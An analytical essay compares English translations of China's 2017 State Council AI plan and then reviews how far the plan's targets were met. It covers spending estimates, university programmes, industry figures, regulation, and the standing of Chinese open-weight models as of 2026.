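The choice between "security" and "safety" matters most in the 2025 goal. In DigiChina's version, China will form "AI security assessment and control capabilities", while FLIA's version has "safety assessment". Someone searching DigiChina's text for early Chinese commitments on AI safety could miss this one. The related subsection in part five gives no reason to prefer either word throughout, because it covers national security and the protection of secrets, then jobs and ethics, and finally cybersecurity and the testing of AI products.

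Translators of later documents have been more open about the problem. A note in CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* explains that 安全 can mean "safety" or "security" and that "security" suited most of that document. The ChinAI newsletter's translation, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, uses both words in its title, which is awkward but leaves the choice to the reader.

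Foreign readers can also read too much into the word. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites Matt Sheehan's view that the loosely defined Chinese term has begun to include international concerns, including existential risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The article urges caution about that belief. Even if Sheehan is right about recent documents, in 2017 the State Council mostly spelled out more immediate dangers, such as lost jobs and misused data.

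### The AGI phrase and other technical terms

Box 1 lists research topics in basic theory. The first entry ends with 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which DigiChina mistranslated as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". 数学 means "mathematical", not "data", and 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose", not "common". FLIA's translation, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory", is clumsy but correct.

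通用人工智能, now the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, appears nowhere else in the plan. A researcher who searched DigiChina's translation for "general AI" would therefore conclude that the State Council did not mention the idea in 2017.

The phrase could mean either mathematical models of *general AI* or *general-purpose* mathematical models for ordinary AI, and it is uncertain which was intended. The second reading would fit how the drafters used 通用 elsewhere, for chips, software, computing architectures and, in the same box, methods for swarm intelligence. It also fits the setting, since the phrase comes at the end of an entry on big data and not in the entries on advanced machine learning or brain-inspired computing. However, 通用 stands directly before 人工智能, and a specialist could have read the pair as a fixed term even then. The plan does not define it. On either reading,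 it is one research topic among dozens, with no date or target, so it does not show that China had an AGI programme in 2017.

A clearer reference to human-level ability appears a page earlier, and both translations keep it. The State Council called for "hybrid enhanced intelligence", a combination of people and machines whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. This ambitious aim concerns people working with machines, not a machine that replaces them.

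DigiChina also translated the term for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, as "deep intensive learning". An AI researcher would probably guess what this meant, but a search for the usual name would find nothing. In Box 2, "biological data" became "organic data", and in Box 1, a dropped letter turned "brain-inspired sensing" into "rain-inspired sensing".

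FLIA got reinforcement learning and biological data right, but its text is rougher overall:

- 核高基, an abbreviation for a programme on core electronics, high-end chips and basic software, became "nuclear high base", because 核 can mean either "core" or "nuclear".
- China's two centenary goals, tied to the hundredth anniversaries of the party and the People's Republic, became "two hundred years" goals.
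- 智能化, the spread of AI through the economy and society, became "automation" in part one.
- A system of people, technology, materials and management ended in "pipe", another meaning of the character 管.
- Several research tasks begin "This paper studies", though the plan is not a paper and the Chinese has only the verb "research".

Few of these mistakes would mislead anyone for long, because the English is obviously wrong. DigiChina's are easier to miss because its sentences usually make sense.

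### Money and the military

DigiChina's translation gets two terms wrong on funding, which was also the weakest part of Kania's case for taking the plan seriously. In part four, it calls the AI development funds that leading companies were to set up "bases", perhaps because 基金 (fund) and 基地 (base) begin with the same character. It also translates "government investment funds" as "policy input funds". These errors hide two of the ways the government expected to pay for the plan.

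DigiChina's translation also garbles the industry target for 2020. In the Chinese, the core AI industry is to drive related industries worth more than 1 trillion yuan. DigiChina's sentence ends "exceeding 1 trillion RMB as driven by the scale of related industries", which could suggest that the core industry itself might reach a trillion. Its later targets are clear. The State Council's English summary describes the trillion yuan for 2030 as the "total output value" of AI industries, whereas the Chinese refers only to the "scale" (规模) of the *core* industry.

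In the section on military-civilian integration, the State Council wrote that research on basic AI theory and key common technologies should be organised and guided by military-civilian sharing. DigiChina's translation of this sentence omits the sharing and mentions only research in "common theory and critical common technology" as the basis for a new generation of AI. This is probably the most important loss in that translation, because the Chinese applies military-civilian sharing to the foundations of the field and not just to finished products. The rest of the section makes the general policy plain, but a reader could easily underestimate its reach.

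Both versions also mistranslate two smaller phrases. The strong civilian research teams that were to join defence projects became "people's scientific research forces" in DigiChina's text and "folk scientific research" in FLIA's. Both translate war-gaming (军事推演) as "military deduction", a phrase Kania repeated in her analysis. The State Council's summary uses "drills", which is recognisably military but loses the sense of simulation.

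### Checking a passage without Chinese

Most of these slips would not mislead someone who read the whole plan, but quoting a single line is risky. The lines to correct first in the DigiChina translation are the 2030 goal, the list of dangers in part one, the guiding ideology, the passage on AI funds and the sentence on military-civilian research. The 2030 industry goal needs the most care in the FLIA translation.

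The quickest way to find mistranslations is to compare the two English versions, which reveals errors such as "social theories" and "deep intensive learning". Agreement between them is weaker evidence that a phrase is correct, since both use "military deduction", "robot alienation" and "management" for governance. The two versions may share these errors because they started from similar machine drafts or because one team consulted the other.

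A reader can then check the Chinese text. Both translations keep its order, with the same six parts and numbered boxes, so a reader can find a sentence by its position and paste it into a dictionary or translation program. A word-by-word gloss is more useful than a smooth translation, which may hide the same choices as the two English versions. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which is free to download, gives English equivalents, alternatives and translator's notes for specialist terms.

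Searching the Chinese text for other uses of the same word also helps. For example, 主要 also appears in the phrases translated as "major developed countries" and "main driving force", which shows that "primary" was the translators' choice. When a claim depends on such a choice, the quotation should include the Chinese word.

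## How CSET used the plan, and how far its targets were met

CSET opened in January 2019, eighteen months after the plan came out, and seems never to have translated it. DigiChina's English text was already online, so CSET's analysts either cited that or worked from the Chinese. CSET's translators worked on lesser-known documents related to the plan, while its researchers tried to find out how much of the plan China was carrying out.

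### Which text CSET cited

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) opens with China's aim of becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" and cites DigiChina's translation for the phrase. In a footnote to her testimony before a congressional commission, Peterson (2023), a CSET analyst, labelled a 2016 plan for emerging industries "Original CSET Translation" but cited DigiChina for the AI plan. In 2026, Chan likewise linked to DigiChina for the 2017 plan and to CSET for AI Plus.

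Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, cited the State Council's Chinese text and summarised it themselves. They wrote that the plan was aimed at making China "the world's leading AI power by 2030". That is stronger than the 2030 goal, which does not rank countries. The summary has some basis, since the State Council also wanted China to become a world power in science and technology and to gain a "first-mover advantage" in AI. But they also inferred an "ever-widening gap" between China and less capable nations because AI might be used to build better AI, an argument that is not in the plan.

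They also used the plan to choose three fields to investigate: conventional machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. They then described work at about 30 Chinese organisations.

*AI Education in China and the United States* (Peterson, Goode and Gehlhaus, 2021) examined what schools and universities had done about the plan's call for AI training at every level of education.

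### The documents around the plan

CSET's translation of the 2016 "Internet Plus" AI programme shows that the plan repeated an earlier target. Under that programme, China's AI technology and industry were to reach "international parity" by 2018, with a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan. Fourteen months later, the State Council set much the same goal of parity for 2020. The drafters either had decided that the first date was unrealistic or had a higher standard in mind, but neither document contains a test of parity that would show which.

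The ministries' follow-up plans are easier to check. China's Ministry of Education, in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018), set these goals for 2020:

- 100 majors combining AI with another subject ("AI + X")
- 50 world-class textbooks
- 50 national-level online courses
- 50 AI schools, research institutes or interdisciplinary centres

The ministry also repeated the State Council's phrase about a main world centre of AI innovation. CSET's translators made it plural, "the world's main AI innovation centers", so CSET has published one translation with "primary" and another that allows for several centres.

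The industry ministry's plan for 2018 to 2020, which DigiChina translated, called for face recognition systems to detect more than 97 per cent of faces in complex moving scenes and identify more than 90 per cent correctly. Chinese speech recognition was to average 96 per cent accuracy. Without a named test, a company could meet the speech target by choosing easy recordings.

The chip target is firmer, at 128 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and more than one trillion per watt. Huawei's Ascend 910, launched in August 2019, reached 256 trillion at 310 watts. It doubled the speed target but missed the efficiency target, at about 0.83 trillion per watt. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the chip, so it was a success for Chinese design but not for the domestic supply chain the State Council also wanted.

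### What happened in the universities

In March 2019 the education ministry approved 35 universities to offer a new four-year AI major. It added 180 in February 2020 and 130 in March 2021, for a total of 345. Peterson and colleagues also counted at least 34 universities that opened AI institutes in 2017 and 2018. The AI major is different from an "AI + X" major, so these figures don't measure exactly how far the ministry's targets were met, but they show a fast response.

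Peterson and her co-authors did not assess the institutes' quality, but they warned that universities joining an "AI gold rush" might put together shoddy courses, especially in poorer regions.

They also found that at least three universities had opened their institutes before July 2017, although institutes commonly cite the national plan or the ministry's plan as the reason they exist. Zeng saw provinces relabel existing work in the same way. Counting the institutes that credit the plan would therefore overstate its effect.

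### How much the government spent

The plan had no budget, and by 2018 large estimates of Chinese spending were circulating in Washington. A US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, said that China's total spending on AI systems was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that this was government money or that it was for research, but commentators compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's planned $4 billion for AI and machine learning.

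Acharya and Arnold tried to estimate public spending on AI research and development (R&D) in 2018. They started with the finance ministry's totals for all R&D and then estimated AI's share of each category.

For basic research, CSET used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. A keyword search of a grants database put AI at 3.1 per cent of the money. The foundation's own figures gave 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with automation included. For applied research and development, CSET read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs. Of the 594 sub-projects in those calls, 22 clearly involved AI, or 85 if robotics and "smart" systems are counted.

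The estimate for military AI research was mostly guesswork. The finance ministry had left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it might be military, that 60 per cent of it was R&D, and that the army gave AI about the same share as civilian agencies did.

| Category | All R&D, 2018 (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI R&D (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
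| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Defence | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

They had "very low certainty" in the total and asked readers to treat it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate of a few billion dollars, and at most about ten billion. The US government planned to spend a similar amount in 2020.

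Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit, studied the same question. In a passage that Conservative Daily News (2020) quoted, the institute objected that the two programmes covered only about 10 per cent of the $60 billion China spent on non-defence R&D, and that outsiders were unlikely to be able to study the rest as closely. (The news outlet then described the whole $60 billion as AI research, which is how such numbers get out of hand.)

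The objection weakens the range more than the conclusion. To reach even $20 billion, AI spending would have had to make up about 22 per cent of all the civilian and military R&D money in the table. That is possible only if the programmes Acharya and Arnold sampled were very unrepresentative.

Acharya and Arnold's estimate leaves out most of the money in government guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds. They found 48 such funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. But Chinese guidance funds had raised no more than a third of what they had announced, they invest over several years, and most of these 48 covered many technologies. On generous assumptions, the funds put between $2 billion and $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, little of it for research. Gregory Allen could write of tens of billions in 2019 partly because he was counting government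 commitments to AI in general, including regional funds, rather than one year's research spending.

The military part of the estimate now looks the least accurate. CSET researchers later examined more than 18,300 Chinese army contracts. The South China Morning Post reported their conclusion that China's military might be spending at least as much on AI as America's.

### AGI and the Wuhan experiment

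CSET's researchers were more alarmed in their later work, partly because of a change in definition. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues rejected the term "artificial general intelligence" as too tied to human minds. They instead used "general AI" to mean broadly capable AI, which might be better or worse than a person. By that definition, almost any ambitious AI laboratory is working on general AI.

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reviewed Chinese scientific papers and concluded that China was moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". Those papers are good evidence that serious scientists were pursuing the idea, but weaker evidence of how much the leadership cared about it.

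*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive tasks. It said DeepSeek's success confirmed that China and the United States were racing to build AGI, and it included the national government among those with that goal. A note to this claim cites DeepSeek's description of itself and CSET's earlier study, which had used the looser idea of broadly capable AI.

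Their account of Wuhan itself is more useful. In May 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform" to bring AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. In November 2022 a second group, led by Peking University, set up an institute to build a "large-scale social simulator", which models the behaviour of large numbers of people. Its developers want to use it to test policies and warn officials of problems early. Hannas and his co-authors think contact with real city life is also meant to make the AI more intelligent, and that Beijing will extend the system across China if it works.

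By September 2024 the city's AI computing centre reportedly served 300 companies, and a local newspaper counted more than 1,000 companies in Wuhan using AI. These figures come largely from local officials, newspapers and the centre itself, all of whom had reason to make the project look successful. The evidence for a national roll-out is indirect. The developers say they want one, and the national science foundation has invited research on such simulations.

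Wu Zhaohui, a former vice minister of science, said that the 2017 plan's "hybrid enhanced intelligence" came from scientists' existing ideas about merging brains and machines. In this case, the State Council adopted a research programme that scientists already wanted.

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, extended the argument to robots, drones and vehicles, which they see as China's alternative to relying on large language models. CSET's summary of that report also mentions commercial reasons, which would be enough to explain much of the trend. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of an AGI race "powerful, yet misleading". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes a middle position, that Beijing is spreading AI through the economy while also pursuing AGI, and this describes Wuhan better than the race story does.

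### Orders in some places, a signal in others

CSET's evidence suggests that the plan worked most like an order where a ministry's approval was required. Universities needed the education ministry's permission to offer the AI major, and the ministry approved hundreds. Elsewhere the plan looks more like a signal. The central government did not spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research, and Wuhan's projects came from institutes, a company and a local development zone.

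Chinese researchers have described the plan in similar terms. In *China Artificial Intelligence Talent Training Report* (2022), which CSET translated, Zhang, Yao and colleagues called it "a guiding plan" for the industry's direction and key fields. They thought China was good at coordinating strategy across industries but lacked strategies for the separate parts of the AI industry.

### The industry targets

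On official figures, China has beaten the core industry targets easily.

| Year | Target for core AI industry | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan | 303 billion (Internet Society of China, for the AI industry); about 151 billion (iResearch, a private firm, for the core industry) |
| 2025 | 400 billion yuan | More than 1.2 trillion (industry ministry's estimate, January 2026) |
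| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan | Already exceeded in 2025, on the ministry's estimate |

The two figures for 2020 show how much the result depends on the definition. The Internet Society of China, which the industry ministry supervises, reported twice the target, while iResearch's figure only just reached it. A slightly stricter count than iResearch's would have missed the target.

Later figures have the same problem. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, put the core industry at 578 billion yuan in 2023. The ministry's estimate of more than 1.2 trillion for 2025 implies that the industry doubled in two years. AI businesses did grow quickly, but counting more kinds of company would produce the same jump. If the ministry's estimate is twice too high, China has still met the 2025 target, but the claim that it has already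 met the 2030 target is wrong.

The targets for related industries are harder still to check. iResearch put the size of these industries at about 570 billion yuan in 2020, well short of the State Council's target of 1 trillion. There does not seem to be an official data series to compare with the 5 trillion target for 2025.

### Laws and ethics by 2025

By 2025 China had most of the first system of AI laws, norms and policies that the State Council wanted. An expert committee under the science ministry issued ethical norms in 2021. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI in August 2023. AI-generated content has needed labels since September 2025.

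China still had no general AI law at the end of 2025. The State Council had put a draft on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025. In October 2025 the national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, a day after the deadline.

The goal was only a first system and covered regulations as well as laws, so it can reasonably be called met. It is less certain whether China met the companion goal, an ability to assess and control AI's safety or security. Companies whose public AI services could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. These requirements give officials a procedure and considerable power over companies, but they do not show that officials could control a dangerous model.

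### Chinese AI in late 2026

The goal that some Chinese technologies and applications should lead the world by 2025 appears to have been met, at least for models that anyone can download. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that have openly released strong systems for coding, reasoning and other tasks, priced to undercut American rivals.

In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare downloadable models with the best public closed models. He estimated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was about six months behind. In "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap for cybersecurity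 skills alone.

Raschka's figure and Epoch AI's estimate both compare downloadable models with closed ones and exclude models that companies keep to themselves, so neither directly measures China against the United States. They also cover only part of the 2030 goal, which includes theory and applications. But Raschka's figure suggests that China is close behind in general-purpose models. Epoch AI's estimate is for downloadable models in general, so it does not show how far China trails in cybersecurity.

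Over the next four years, the United States has the advantage in computing power. Chan told Congress that America would have "the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI. China may do better in applications. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese factories that use open models produce industrial data, which can then improve AI without the most advanced chips. If China meets the 2030 goal, it may do so through factories and robots while American companies still have the strongest models.

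### Did the plan cause this?

Meeting a target does not show that the plan worked, because no one can observe how China would have done without it. Triolo and Goodrich noted that the country's technology giants had invested heavily in AI "well before the government set targets". The core industry figures mostly measure company sales, which a worldwide boom would have raised anyway.

The case for crediting the plan with China's progress in language models is also weak. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and built a kind of system that the State Council had not singled out in 2017. The plan is more likely to have had an influence through education, but slowly, because the first students on the new four-year AI major could not graduate until 2023.

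The link is closest for regulation because the government writes the rules, though events after 2017 shaped most of their content. Officials now also have newer instructions to follow. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) calls the 15th Five-Year Plan the "central orienting document" for Chinese policy through 2030. The education ministry wrote its 2018 plan to carry out the State Council's 2017 document, but the opening of its later "AI + Education" Action Plan, which CSET also translated, cites AI Plus instead.
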